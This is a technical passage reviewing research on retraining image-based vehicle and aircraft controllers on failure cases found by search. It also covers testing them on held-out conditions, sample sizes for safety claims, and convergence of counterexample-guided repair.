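where $TP$ is the number of car pixels that the network labels correctly, $FP$ the number of other pixels it labels as car, and $FN$ the number of car pixels it misses. The second is that the image differs from those the search has already kept. To measure this, a network trained on ImageNet converts each image into a list of features, and the search computes the distance between the lists. Turning the camera slightly shifts every pixel but changes these features little, so it doesn't count as a new situation.

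DESIGNATE also rejects an image if the segmentation network does much worse on it than on AirSim's picture of the same scene, because the GAN may have left out a car. This removes some artifacts without human judges, but it can also remove realistic images that the network segments incorrectly.

Each method could add up to 900 images to the original 2,975 for retraining. Attaoui and colleagues trained for 100 epochs and repeated the training ten times. In a second experiment, they used photographs of the surface of Mars and a simulator they had built, and measured the average overlap over all terrain classes. The table gives the median overlap on real photographs and, for Cityscapes, also the first quartile, the value that a quarter of the photographs fall below.

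| Retraining | Cityscapes, median | Cityscapes, first quartile | Mars, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Longer training, no new images | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Random GAN images | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.49 |
| Failures, no diversity objective | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Failures that differ in pixels | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Failures that differ in features (DESIGNATE) | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
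| As DESIGNATE, without the GAN | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.46 |

Most of the benefit of targeting came from variety, and searching only for the worst failures did little better than sampling at random. On Cityscapes, longer training raised the median by 0.02, random GAN images added 0.01, searching for failures added another 0.01, and requiring the failures to have different features added 0.04, half of the total gain. On Mars, the same steps added 0.03, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.03.

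The comparison is fair in the amount of data. DESIGNATE kept 721 images on average for Cityscapes, so the network retrained on random images had, if anything, more images. The search and the random method each generated about 1,200 images, so they used similar amounts of compute for rendering.

It is unclear whether the images needed to be failures. Attaoui and colleagues didn't test a search that looked for varied images and ignored the network's errors. The search without a diversity objective found failures that were harder for the original network than DESIGNATE's, with a median overlap of 0.67 compared with 0.77, but they were less useful for retraining. A varied set of ordinary images might have done nearly as well as DESIGNATE.

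Their diversity figures are also inconsistent. They set the threshold for a new situation at 18, which they describe as the median distance between random images, but in their results that median is 10.99 and the maximum is 12.34. Unless the two sets of random images differed, one of these figures must be wrong.

The size of the benefit also depends on the measure. On Cityscapes, a result from the network retrained with DESIGNATE is higher than one from the network retrained on random images about 61% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. On Mars, the median rose by 0.09 but the average rose by only 0.04, because the third quartile fell from 0.77 to 0.69. Longer training alone lowered the third quartile further, to 0.63, so the new images did not cause the drop.

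TACTIC, another method in the study, does search latent codes. It changes the weather in existing photographs, adjusting the weather-style code until the segmentation network does badly. Retraining on its images gave a median of 0.84 on Cityscapes, no better than longer training. TACTIC had an unfair advantage, because its 220 starting photographs came from the validation set that Attaoui and colleagues used for testing. They found that its images of rain and daytime snow no longer showed any cars, although the labels still marked them. The result is therefore stronger evidence against training on mislabelled images than against searching latent codes.

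Dreossi and colleagues also found that well-spread failures make good training data. They added 750 failures to 1,500 original images and tested the detector on other images from the same program. Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of cars the detector finds. The table gives the average gain over five test sets, in percentage points.

| Added or altered images | Precision | Recall |
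|---|---|---|
| Crops, flips and blur of half the old images | 4.9 | 4.5 |
| Failures, sampled at random | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| Failures, evenly spread (Halton) | 16.1 | 14.6 |
| Failures, from a search that concentrates on them | 16.1 | 6.2 |
| Failures, with a minimum distance between them | 15.0 | 14.3 |

The concentrated search matched the evenly spread failures in precision but gained less than half as much in recall. Dreossi and colleagues attribute the better overall performance of the Halton samples to their variety. The differences among the other three kinds of failure are small.

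The larger gap between training on failures and using standard augmentation is limited evidence for targeting, because the comparison lacks a detector trained on 750 ordinary new images. All five test sets also consisted of failures of the original detector, which puts that detector at a disadvantage and favours training on similar images.

Dreossi and colleagues also used the common features of past failures, such as particular cars and backgrounds, to direct the search. They report that 250 of the resulting images improved the detector about as much as 750 failures from other methods. But in another experiment in the paper, adding about 255 randomly sampled failures gave a precision of 0.820 on one test set, compared with 0.800 when 750 were added. About 250 failures may therefore have been enough regardless of how they were found.

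### Dividing a fixed budget by failure rate

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) compare targeted and untargeted data over several rounds. They retrain driving models that plan a path from camera images. They reconstruct real streets in 3D and insert a parked vehicle and a pedestrian who steps out from behind it. They vary scene settings rather than latent codes.

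Their method groups the scenes into four bins by how many seconds the car has before a collision when the pedestrian first becomes visible. After each round, it measures the failure rate $m(b)$ in every bin and gives the bin this share of the next round's scenes:

$$q(b) = \frac{\max\{m(b), \epsilon\}}{\sum_{b'} \max\{m(b'), \epsilon\}}.$$

For example, failure rates of 60, 30, 20 and 10% would give shares of 50, 25, 17 and 8%. The small constant $\epsilon$ ensures that even a bin without failures receives some scenes.

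For one model, ReCogDrive, Luo and colleagues compared four ways of dividing the scenes, all starting from the same first-round model and using the same number of training steps. On scenes from streets not used for training, the collision-free rate was 0.691 with equal shares for the four bins, and random sampling levelled off at about the same value. The rate rose to 0.723 with shares based on the failure rates after the first round, and to 0.751 with shares updated after every round. Targeting thus gained 6 percentage points over equal shares, and nearly half of that came from the updates.

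The test set has 200 scenarios from 20 streets, so 6 points correspond to about 12 scenarios. The scores come from plans the model makes at fixed points along a route, not from closed-loop driving. In the same study, another model, AutoVLA, raised its collision-free rate on such plans from 0.261 to 0.579, but its share of closed-loop runs with a pedestrian collision rose from 0.356 to 0.749. A further stage of closed-loop training reduced that share to 0.123. Luo and colleagues did not use closed-loop driving to compare ways of dividing the scenes.

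They also show that training on failures alone can make the collision-free rate misleading. Each scene with a pedestrian normally has a counterpart without one, in which the car should slow down before the parked vehicle and then drive on. When they left these counterparts out of the training data, the collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.669 to 0.224 because the model had learned to brake everywhere. A fair comparison between failures and ordinary data therefore has to include tests in which the old controller did well.

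### How far the results agree

TaxiNet did 3 points worse when retrained with added failures from the search than with added ordinary images, but the network in the DESIGNATE study did better with failures. The failures were of different kinds. The TaxiNet search converged on the intersection, with about 79% of its samples between 1,400 and 1,600 m, while DESIGNATE's diversity objective discouraged such concentration. When Attaoui and colleagues removed that objective, the advantage of failures over random images shrank to 0.01 on both Cityscapes and Mars, which is much closer to the TaxiNet result.

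Variety is probably only part of the explanation, because the images also differed in whether they showed what the network needed. DESIGNATE's images had to contain cars, and the search discarded views in which a single vehicle filled most of the picture, so the network could usually have found the right answer. At the runway intersection, the markings that TaxiNet needed were hidden. Pictures without visible markings would help little, however varied they were.

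The measures also differ. Overlap is an average over pixels and photographs, so a few badly handled scenes hardly affect the median. A TaxiNet run fails if the aircraft strays too far even once after the first 10 seconds, so a small loss of accuracy in many places can cause many failures. DESIGNATE might therefore show a smaller benefit, or none, in a closed loop. Testing this would require training TaxiNet several times each on equal numbers of ordinary images, concentrated failures and varied failures.

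For now, the safest choice for a controller is to retrain it on many kinds of failures together with ordinary images, and to train a second network on only ordinary images for comparison. The comparison requires one more training run. In the TaxiNet experiment, the network trained on only ordinary images performed better.

### Restoring the image instead of retraining

Engineers can also leave the controller unchanged and correct its images while the vehicle is driving. In *Generalizable Image Repair for Robust Visual Autonomous Racing*, Sobolewski, Mao and colleagues (2025) compared this with retraining, using a simulated model car that steers from camera images. They retrained one controller on clean images and three kinds of disturbance (darkness, speckled noise and rain), without searching for failures. They also trained GANs on the same disturbances to clean each image before the original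 controller received it. The best GAN also learned to keep the controller's action the same as for the clean image. Averaged over all conditions, the typical distance from the centre of the track was 1.81 m with retraining and 1.39 m with restoration. In fog, which neither method had trained on, retraining raised the original controller's error from 1.14 to 2.34 m, while restoration gave 1.09 m. When fog replaced rain in the training data, restoration had a smaller advantage, with an error of 1.53 m against 1.68 m for retraining. The result also depended on the GAN, as only 6 of the 13 restoration variants beat the retrained controller in the first experiment and 5 of 13 in the second. The original controller drove better in fog than in clear conditions, where its error was 1.55 m, so differences of a few tenths of a metre may be chance. Restoration also requires running a generator in the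 vehicle, where an image artifact can affect the steering directly instead of only the training data.

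## Testing the retrained controller on conditions it has not seen

Sobolewski and colleagues compared image restoration with retraining in fog, a condition held out from training, but the fog images came from the same simulator as the training images. Engineers can make the test stricter by replacing the generator, the simulator, the location, the camera images or the whole vehicle. Each replacement removes something the controller may have adapted to.

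### What a pass leaves open

The table lists the possible tests, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Test | What a pass shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New latent codes, same generator | The controller has learned more than the individual failures in its training set | It may have adapted to the generator's traces and position errors |
| A second generator | The improvement doesn't depend on one generator's traces | Both generators may have the same gaps if they trained on the same recordings |
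| An independent simulator | The controller copes, in a closed loop, with scenes drawn from the correct position | Real light, lenses and dirt may look different |
| An unseen place or season | The improvement carries over to new scenery | Other places may differ more, and a simulated place still lacks real images |
| Recorded real images | The network reads real images correctly along a route that somebody drove | Errors may build up once the controller steers |
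| Closed-loop runs on a real vehicle | The whole system works in the conditions of the test | Rare conditions hardly ever occur in a few runs |

The order is only rough, because a simulator responds to the controller's actions but lacks real images, while a recording has real images but cannot respond. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of how simulated driving tests differ from real ones, and they stress that a fixed recording cannot capture how the vehicle's actions change its later sensor input. Engineers therefore need both kinds of test before they put the controller on a vehicle.

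According to the same review, studies that combine simulators have not shown that results on which the simulators agree will also hold on a physical vehicle. For example, if both simulators draw shadows too softly, a controller that fails in hard shadows can pass in both.

Engineers can check a simulator by rendering the scenes of a real recording and running the controller on both the recorded and the rendered images. *NeuroNCAP* (2024) reports such a check for a simulator that reconstructs streets from recorded drives. On 14 recorded sequences, two driving networks planned paths that deviated from the recorded route by about the same amount with either set of images. This is good evidence that the rendered images are adequate for testing close to the recorded route, but once the car leaves that route, there are no real images to compare them with.

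Retraining can also invalidate such a check. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their review that the gap between simulation and reality depends on the driving system as well as on the simulator. The old controller may ignore fine texture that differs between rendered and real images, while the retrained one may have learned to use it. Engineers should therefore repeat the check with the new controller.

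### Keeping the held-out condition out of every training set

Engineers must keep the held-out condition out of the training data for both the controller and the generator, which Agarwal and Chinchali did not do with their night images. Engineers must also keep it out of the search for failures. Suppose they want to test the controller at a second airport. If they search for failures there and add only similar-looking images from the first airport, the training data contains no images of the second airport, but the test results have still guided the choice of data.

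The safest procedure is to set the condition aside before training anything:

1. Choose the held-out places, dates or objects, and remove every recording that contains them.
2. Train the generator and the original controller on the remaining recordings.
3. Run the search, set the thresholds of the validity checks, and choose the weight of the failures and the length of training, using a separate development set.
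4. Test the finished controller on the held-out condition once.

If engineers use first-round failures on the held-out runway to decide what to add in the second round, that runway becomes part of the development set. They then need another runway for the final test.

Researchers should divide the data into training and test sets by place or by drive, not by image. At 5 m/s, a camera that takes 20 images a second records one every 25 cm. If images are assigned at random, nearly every test image has an almost identical neighbour in the training set, and a network can do well by memorizing the runway or street. Dividing by drive keeps these neighbours together, but if every drive followed the same route, the test images still show a place the network was trained on.

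Luo and colleagues split their reconstructed streets by original driving log, using 100 for training, 20 for development and 20 for a sealed test set. They used the development set to choose which version of the network to keep and which failures to generate next. To make sure the retrained models still drove normally, they also rejected versions whose error on ordinary driving had risen by more than 10%. They measured that error on the full validation part of the nuScenes collection, which includes the original images of the sealed streets. The test set therefore leaked slightly into the choice of network, through those images but not through the inserted pedestrians.

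Weather is harder to hold out than a place when the generator has learned from a very large collection of pictures. *LLM-Generated Fault Scenarios for Evaluating Perception-Driven Lane Following in Autonomous Edge Systems* (2026) describes using Stable Diffusion 2.1, a general-purpose diffusion model, to turn test images for a small robot into scenes with fog, rain or ice. Such a model has almost certainly trained on many pictures of fog, so fog would not be a held-out condition for a controller retrained on its images, though the robot's own test track could be.

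If only a few places are available, engineers can hold out each in turn. With five runways, they would train five generators and five controllers, each on four runways, and test each controller on the runway left out of its training. This is practical for the small taxiing networks but hardly so for a large driving model.

### Retraining TaxiNet on states that lead off the runway

Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal (2024), in *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, retrained TaxiNet on failures from one runway and tested it on another. Like Fremont and colleagues, they searched for failures in a simulator, X-Plane, rather than among latent codes. They varied the aircraft's position and heading, the time of day (morning, evening or night) and the sky (clear or overcast).

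They looked for the backward reachable tube, the set of starting states from which the controller takes the aircraft off the runway within a given time, here 10 seconds. For a starting state $x$ and environment $d$, let

$$V(x,d) = \min_{0\le \tau\le 10\,\text{s}} \big(B - |p(\tau)|\big),$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the aircraft's distance from the centreline after $\tau$ seconds and $B$ is the distance at which it leaves the runway. The aircraft fails if $V \le 0$. Chakraborty and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate $V$ for every state and environment, and the states where the estimate is zero or below form the neural reachable tube. The volume of the tube is the share of starting states that lead to failure.

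The program can make the estimate without simulating complete runs because an equation relates the value at each state to the value at the state the aircraft reaches a moment later. It needs only the controller's action at each sampled state. Rendering the images for about a million states, running TaxiNet on them and training the network took about 15 hours. Chakraborty and colleagues estimate that simulating a million complete runs would have taken 70 days.

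The tube revealed some unexpected failures. From one starting state in the morning, TaxiNet mistook a side marking for the centreline and steered the aircraft off the runway. At night the marking was too dark to see, and the aircraft taxied safely from the same state.

Chakraborty and colleagues took failure images from a runway at Grant County International Airport, in clear weather in the morning and at night, and labelled them with the true position and heading. They added these images to the original training set, repeating them to give them more weight, and trained the existing network further. The volume of the tube fell by 20%. On a runway at Atlanta, which was not in the added data, the average error of the network's estimates fell by 10% over 125 random trajectories.

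At Atlanta, the retrained controller failed from some starting states where the original had succeeded, which Chakraborty and colleagues attribute to catastrophic forgetting. It still left the runway where another runway merges from the right, a layout missing from the added images. TaxiNet failed at a similar layout, a runway intersection, in experiments by Fremont and colleagues, and even adding images of that layout did not solve the problem.

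The 20% figure is hard to translate into a change in safety. Chakraborty and colleagues call it an overall reduction but don't specify which runways and times of day it covers, so it may mostly reflect the runway that supplied the failures. The volume also weights every starting state equally, but an aircraft rarely starts taxiing 9 m from the centreline and pointing away from it.

Retraining cannot fix some of the remaining failures. In their earlier study, Chakraborty and Bansal computed a second tube for an aircraft with perfect estimates of its state, and it still contained some states near the edge. Suppose that 10% of starting states lead to failure even with perfect estimates, and that retraining shrinks the tube from 25% to 20% of the states. Retraining has then removed 5 of the 15 percentage points that better perception could remove, or a third. Engineers should report the tube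 for perfect perception alongside the tubes from before and after retraining.

### Comparing retraining with a fallback

Chakraborty and colleagues also tried leaving TaxiNet unchanged and adding a failure detector, a second network that predicts from each image whether the aircraft is heading for a failure. When it predicts one, the aircraft slows by 0.01 m/s. With the detector, the tube's volume fell from 25.75% to 14.83%, a relative reduction of 42%.

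This is about twice the 20% from retraining, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the retrained controller keeps taxiing at 5 m/s, while the fallback slows the aircraft and may eventually stop it. Stopping on the runway counts as a success because the only failure is leaving it. The volume of the tube should therefore come with a measure of how far the aircraft gets, just as Luo and colleagues measured progress as well as collisions.

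The 10-second limit also favours the fallback. The system processed 25 images a second, and at that rate constant alarms lower the speed from 5 to 2.5 m/s in 10 seconds. The aircraft then covers 37.5 m instead of 50 m, so it may not have reached the edge when the 10 seconds end. The controller in this study also sets the turning rate directly, so a slower aircraft turns in a tighter circle. If the aircraft steered with a wheel, as in the taxiing equations given earlier, its turning rate would fall with its speed, and slowing down would help less.

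The detector's own test is a good example of holding out both place and time. Chakraborty and colleagues trained it on morning and night images from three runways, including one at Atlanta, then tested it on evening images from those three and from two new ones, at Newark and San Francisco. They set its threshold to catch 99.5% of failure images. At Newark, it caught 98.1% in clear weather and 98.8% under cloud. At San Francisco, it caught 99.9%, but only about 70% of its judgments were correct because it raised so many false alarms, each of which would slow the aircraft unnecessarily. The statistical guarantee behind the threshold holds only if the test images come from the same distribution as the images used to set it, and images from a new runway do not.

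Engineers could combine the two methods, but they would have to retrain the detector after retraining the controller. The detector's labels mark the images from which the old controller failed, and the new controller fails from different ones. Engineers would also need a runway other than Atlanta's for the final test, because the detector was trained on that one.

### Prediction error and failure in the loop

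The 10% fall in prediction error at Atlanta is weak evidence that the aircraft became safer there, because the error in a given state does not reliably indicate whether the aircraft will stay on the runway. Chakraborty and colleagues marked every state in which TaxiNet's error exceeded a threshold and found that these states overlapped poorly with the tube. The aircraft taxied safely from some states with large errors, because later estimates corrected its course, but left the runway from some states where the initial error was small. Raising or lowering the threshold did not make the two sets match.

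The steering rule explains part of the mismatch. If the network's errors in position and heading are $e_p$ and $e_\psi$, the steering angle is wrong by

$$\Delta\phi = -0.74\,e_p - 0.44\,e_\psi .$$

If the network estimates the aircraft's position 1 m too far to the right and its heading 1.68 degrees too far to the left, the errors cancel and the steering angle is correct. If the heading error is instead 1.68 degrees to the right, the steering angle is off by about 1.5 degrees, although both errors are as large as before. The direction of a single error also matters. When the aircraft is 6 m to the right of the centreline, an estimate of 8 m makes it turn back more sharply, which is usually harmless. An estimate of 4 m makes it turn back too slowly, which can cause a failure near the edge.

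Two other warning signs did no better. Chakraborty and colleagues trained five versions of TaxiNet from different random starting values and marked the states where the versions' estimates disagreed. All five agreed on a wrong estimate in some states that led to failure, and they disagreed in some safe states near the middle of the runway. A method that flags images unlike those in the training set matched the tube more closely but still missed many failures.

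The same mismatch appears with cars. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (2021) reports that, for steering networks trained on real images, errors on fixed images correlate only weakly with driving in a simulator. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) cites earlier work in which two networks with similar prediction errors drove very differently. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco, 2026) reports the mismatch on a full-size Volkswagen Passat. The researchers altered the car's camera images as it drove, and some alterations that had little effect on the network's steering in recordings made the moving car unstable or caused it to fail.

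Recordings are still useful for checking whether a network can interpret real images at all. But when a retrained network does better on recordings, engineers still have to test it while it steers, because its closed-loop driving may have got worse, as AutoVLA's did.

### Runs on real vehicles

Even closed-loop tests in simulation can give the wrong result. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares simulated and real runs of a model car that steers from camera images. The car's network was trained on 50 laps in one room and was not retrained on failures. The table gives the number of failed runs in an easy and a hard scenario in that room, and in a third scenario in a room that was not in the training data. "Mixed" means that virtual objects were added to the real camera images.

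| Scenario | Real car, real images | Full simulation | Real car, simulated images | Real car, mixed images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar room, easy | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Familiar room, hard | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unseen room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

In total, the car failed in 3 of 13 real runs and 5 of 13 fully simulated ones. The totals are close, but the simulated and real outcomes matched only in the easy scenario. For this reason, Lambertenghi and colleagues recommend in their 2026 review that researchers report how often a system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and how often the reverse happens, instead of only comparing totals.

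The result for the unseen room matters most for retraining. The simulated room had photographs of the real floor as textures and lane markings in the right places, and the network completed every run. In the real room, the car left the track every time after about 37% of the lap. The lane markings there were narrower than in the familiar room, the floor was a different colour and the background was cluttered. Testing in a new simulated room was therefore no substitute for testing in a real one. Using real hardware doesn't by itself make a test realistic either. In the hard scenario, the real car failed on simulated images just as the simulated car did, so the images caused the false alarm rather than the car's motion.

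Only a few studies have tested a retrained network on a real road. Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco trained the Passat's network further on images with computed disturbances, then tested it with real ones, such as rain and glare. They report that it drove better in these conditions than before and equally well in ordinary ones. The computed disturbances came from a library of image effects, not from a search for failures. The weather was new to the network, but they tested it on the same 450-metre street it had trained on, so the result provides no evidence about other streets.

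Luo and colleagues come closer to a full test of the retraining cycle. They retrained ReCogDrive on failures in reconstructed streets, then tested it in a full-size car without further training on real images. When a pedestrian emerged from behind a vehicle, the retrained model passed safely in 4 of 5 runs and the original in 1 of 5. These results agree with those on the sealed set of simulated scenes, where retraining raised the collision-free rate from 0.390 to 0.765. However, the training images came from reconstructions of real streets, and a controller retrained on images generated entirely from latent codes may transfer less well.

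A failure found in simulation can also be hard to reproduce on a test track. *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes runs in which the simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not reproduce a slight uphill slope. Small errors in the starting position had a similar effect. When a retrained controller passes on the track, engineers should therefore rerun the old controller there. If the old controller also passes, the track runs have not reproduced the failure, and the new controller's success is no evidence that retraining fixed it.

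### How many runs a claim needs

If a controller fails with probability $p$ in each run, it completes $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest failure rate that is still compatible with such a result at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

A hundred runs without failure show that the failure rate is probably below 3%. Showing that it is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs, all without failure. In *FalconWing* (2025), a small aircraft that lands by camera succeeded in all ten of its simulated landings. The exact formula gives an upper limit of 26% on its failure rate, so the aircraft could still fail in about one landing in four.

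The bound holds only for runs drawn from the conditions in which the vehicle will operate. If engineers rerun 300 old failures and the retrained controller passes them all, they know those failures are fixed, but not how often the controller fails in ordinary use. They need a random sample of operating conditions to estimate the failure rate, and a separate list of old failures to check that none return.

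The runs must also be independent. The small robot's test set mentioned earlier contains 350,751 images, but the diffusion model made them from 796 originals, or about 440 versions of each. If a network made no mistake on any of them, the formula with $n = 350{,}751$ would put the error rate below 0.001%. Counting only the originals gives 0.4%, and even those came from a single track. Between these extremes, statisticians use an effective number of runs. If each place supplies $m$ runs and the results of two runs from the same place have a correlation of $\rho$,

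$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}.$$

Luo and colleagues' sealed set has 200 scenarios, ten from each of 20 streets. If the correlation between results from the same street were 0.3, the set would provide about as much information as 54 independent scenarios.

To compare the old controller with the new one, engineers should run both under exactly the same conditions. Suppose that the old controller fails in 100 of 1,000 runs and the new one in 80. If the runs were unrelated, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.3 points, so it could easily be chance. With matched runs, only the conditions in which the two controllers differ matter:

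| | Only the old one fails | Only the new one fails | Probability of so uneven a split by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few changes | 25 | 5 | 0.03% |
| Many changes | 60 | 40 | 6% |

Both rows have the same totals, 100 and 80. Retraining has almost certainly helped in the first row, but the evidence is weaker in the second, where the new controller fails under 40 conditions that the old one handled. An operator who knows the old controller's weak spots and avoids them might be worse off with the new one. Engineers should therefore list the new failures separately and check what they have in common, as Chakraborty and colleagues did by marking where the retrained TaxiNet got worse.

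By the same reasoning, the real car's increase from 1 safe passage to 4 after retraining is only suggestive. If the original and retrained models were equally good, the retrained one would still do at least this much better by chance about 10% of the time.

More test runs do not make up for having trained only one network. Suppose that networks trained on the same data with different random seeds differ in their success rates by a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, and that each network completes 4,000 runs, which adds a standard error of about 0.6 points. Comparing one old network with one new one then gives a standard error of

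$$\sqrt{2\,(3^2 + 0.6^2)} \approx 4.3 \text{ points},$$

and even an unlimited number of runs would reduce it only to 4.2. Training five networks of each kind reduces it to 1.9. The five versions of TaxiNet that disagreed about the same images suggest that such differences are real, but Chakraborty and colleagues report the 20% reduction for a single retrained network.

A single success rate can also hide how the controller succeeds. Luo and colleagues scored each part of the manoeuvre separately and found that the retrained models had learned to slow down before they reached the parked vehicle, but still braked too little once the pedestrian appeared. The car might therefore still endanger a pedestrian who steps out where nothing prompts it to slow down beforehand.

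## Whether repeated search and retraining comes to an end

After one round of retraining, ReCogDrive had a collision-free rate of only 0.667 on the sealed test scenes, so Luo and colleagues searched for failures again and retrained it four more times. Engineers who repeat this cycle need to know whether it will end and, if it does, how safe the controller will be.

### Three meanings of convergence

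Engineers might say the cycle has converged when the search finds no more failures, when the failure rate under random latent codes, $R_g$, is close to zero, or when the failure rate with the real camera, $R_h$, has fallen. The search can stop finding failures before $R_g$ is close to zero, and $R_g$ can get close to zero without $R_h$ falling.

A search can find no failures even when random sampling still finds some. Clavière, Dutta and Sankaranarayanan (2019), in *Trajectory Tracking Control for Robotic Vehicles Using Counterexample Guided Training*, trained small networks to keep a simulated car or quadrotor near a set path. The networks receive the vehicle's position, orientation and speed instead of images, so the samples were starting states rather than latent codes. They tested networks saved during training with 250 random starting states and with a 250-run search, which repeatedly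 shifts the starting state in the direction that brings the vehicle closer to leaving its safe region. For one car network, the search found no failures, but the random starts produced two.

The quadrotor gave the opposite result. For each of the ten networks, the random starts produced no failures, while the search found between 7 and 47. By the $3/n$ rule, the failure rate could still be as high as about 1.2% after 250 runs without a failure, and a directed search can find many failures even when so few starting states lead to one.

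The failure rate can also fall in simulation while real performance gets worse. Luo and colleagues followed their five rounds with two rounds of closed-loop training in the reconstructed streets. For ReCogDrive, the share of simulated runs in which the car passed the pedestrian safely rose from 0.429 to 0.859. The real car passed safely in 2 of 5 runs, down from 4 of 5. Five runs are too few to prove a decline, but on recordings from the test track, the collision-free rate of the planned paths also fell, from 0.989 to 0.645, below the original model's 0.781. Luo and colleagues suggest that closed-loop training favoured the first point of each planned path over the rest. That may explain much of the fall on recordings, where the score depends on the whole path.

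### Repair as an optimisation problem

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, asked whether alternating between search and repair must end after finitely many rounds. Let $x$ be an input from a set $X$, and let $f(\theta, x)$ be a number that is negative exactly when a network with parameters $\theta$ violates its requirement on $x$. Let $J(\theta)$ measure how badly the network does its ordinary task. Repair then means solving

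$$\min_\theta\ J(\theta) \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(\theta, x) \ge 0 \ \text{ for all } x \in X.$$

Mathematicians call this robust optimisation. The difficulty is that $X$ usually contains infinitely many inputs, each of which adds a constraint. The alternation handles only finitely many at a time:

1. Find the parameters $\theta_N$ that minimise $J$ while satisfying the constraints for the failures found so far, $x_1, \dots, x_N$.
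2. Find the input $x_{N+1}$ on which $f(\theta_N, x)$ is lowest.
3. Stop if $f(\theta_N, x_{N+1}) \ge 0$. Otherwise, add $x_{N+1}$ to the list and repeat.

If the alternation between search and retraining stops, the final parameters $\theta_N$ are the best possible repair. They satisfy all the constraints, and they minimise $J$ under only some of them, so no other parameters that satisfy all the constraints can give a lower $J$.

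For an image-based controller, $x$ would be a starting state with a sequence of latent codes, and $f$ could be the smallest distance between the aircraft and the limit during the run. The search would then have to find the worst failure, and training would have to remove every failure on the list. The retraining cycle usually meets neither requirement. Ordinary training minimises an average error, so it may leave some failures in place.

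Boetius and colleagues proved results involving ReLU neurons, which output a weighted sum of their inputs if that sum is positive and zero otherwise, and polytopes, which are regions with flat sides.

| Network | Inputs | The search returns | Must it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, linear requirement | Bounded polytope | The worst failure | Yes |
| Linear classifier or single ReLU neuron, linear requirement | Box | The worst failure | Yes |
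| ReLU network | Unbounded | The worst failure | No |
| Any, even linear regression | Bounded or unbounded | Any failure | No |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst failure | Unknown |

The proof for linear regression uses the fact that a linear function on a polytope is always lowest at a corner. The search therefore only needs to consider corners, and since there are finitely many, it eventually returns one that an earlier search already found. Training has made $f$ non-negative at that corner, and since it is the worst input, $f$ is non-negative everywhere. A box in four dimensions has 16 corners, so the 17th search at the latest finds no failure.

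This argument doesn't apply to a network with several layers, because the network's worst input can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever training changes the parameters.

With unbounded inputs, the alternation can run away from the solution. In one construction by Boetius and colleagues, a single parameter $\theta$ must satisfy

$$\max(0,\ \theta - x) + \max(0,\ -\theta) \ge 1 \quad\text{for every real number } x,$$

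and training minimises $J = \max(0, -\theta)$. The best solution is $\theta = -1$, but training prefers values of at least 0, where $J$ is zero. If it starts at $\theta = 0$, the search can return $x = 0$, and training raises $\theta$ to 1. The search then returns $x = 1$, training raises $\theta$ to 2, and so on forever.

Engineers usually keep latent codes within fixed limits, such as the ±0.8 that Katz and colleagues chose, so the retraining cycle falls under the case of a neural network with bounded inputs. Whether the cycle always ends in that case still appears to be an open question. Boetius and Leue (2024), in *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics*, repeat that alternating between search and retraining is not generally guaranteed to end, and they don't resolve the bounded case.

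A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so the set of latent codes is finite. Repeated search and retraining must therefore end if each retraining removes every failure found so far. But a generator with four 32-bit inputs accepts up to $2^{128}$ combinations, so this guarantee has no practical value.

### A cycle that never finishes but nearly succeeds

An endless cycle can still produce a good controller. Boetius and colleagues give a simple example of a cycle that never ends. A parameter $\theta$ starts at 0 and must be at least $z$ for every $z$ between 0 and 1, while training keeps $\theta$ as small as it can. The network fails on every $z$ above $\theta$, so the failing share of the range is $1 - \theta$.

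A search for the worst failure returns $z = 1$. Training raises $\theta$ to 1, and the cycle is finished after one round. Boetius and colleagues instead let the search return

$$z_N = \frac12 - \frac{1}{N+2}$$

in round $N$, which gives 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on. Each of these is a genuine failure when the search returns it, but $\theta$ never reaches 1/2, so more than half of the range goes on failing.

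Suppose instead that the search returns the midpoint of the range that still fails. Then $\theta$ becomes 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and so on. The failing share after $k$ rounds is $2^{-k}$, which never reaches zero, so this cycle never ends either.

| The search returns | Failing share after 1 round | After 3 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The worst failure | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The midpoint of the failing range | 50% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
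| The sequence of Boetius and colleagues | 83.3% | 70% | 58.3% |

A search that picks a failing $z$ at random also halves the failing share on average. Safety therefore depends on how much of the failing range each round removes, and a proof that the cycle may never end gives no information about that amount.

With a limited budget, the midpoint cycle would stop. Suppose each round begins with 250 random samples to locate the failing range. After ten rounds, there is about a 78% chance that all 250 samples miss it, and in that case the engineers would conclude that no failures are left.

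In the example, raising $\theta$ never causes a new failure. But retraining a real controller's neural network on one kind of image can make it fail on another, so the failing share may go up as well as down.

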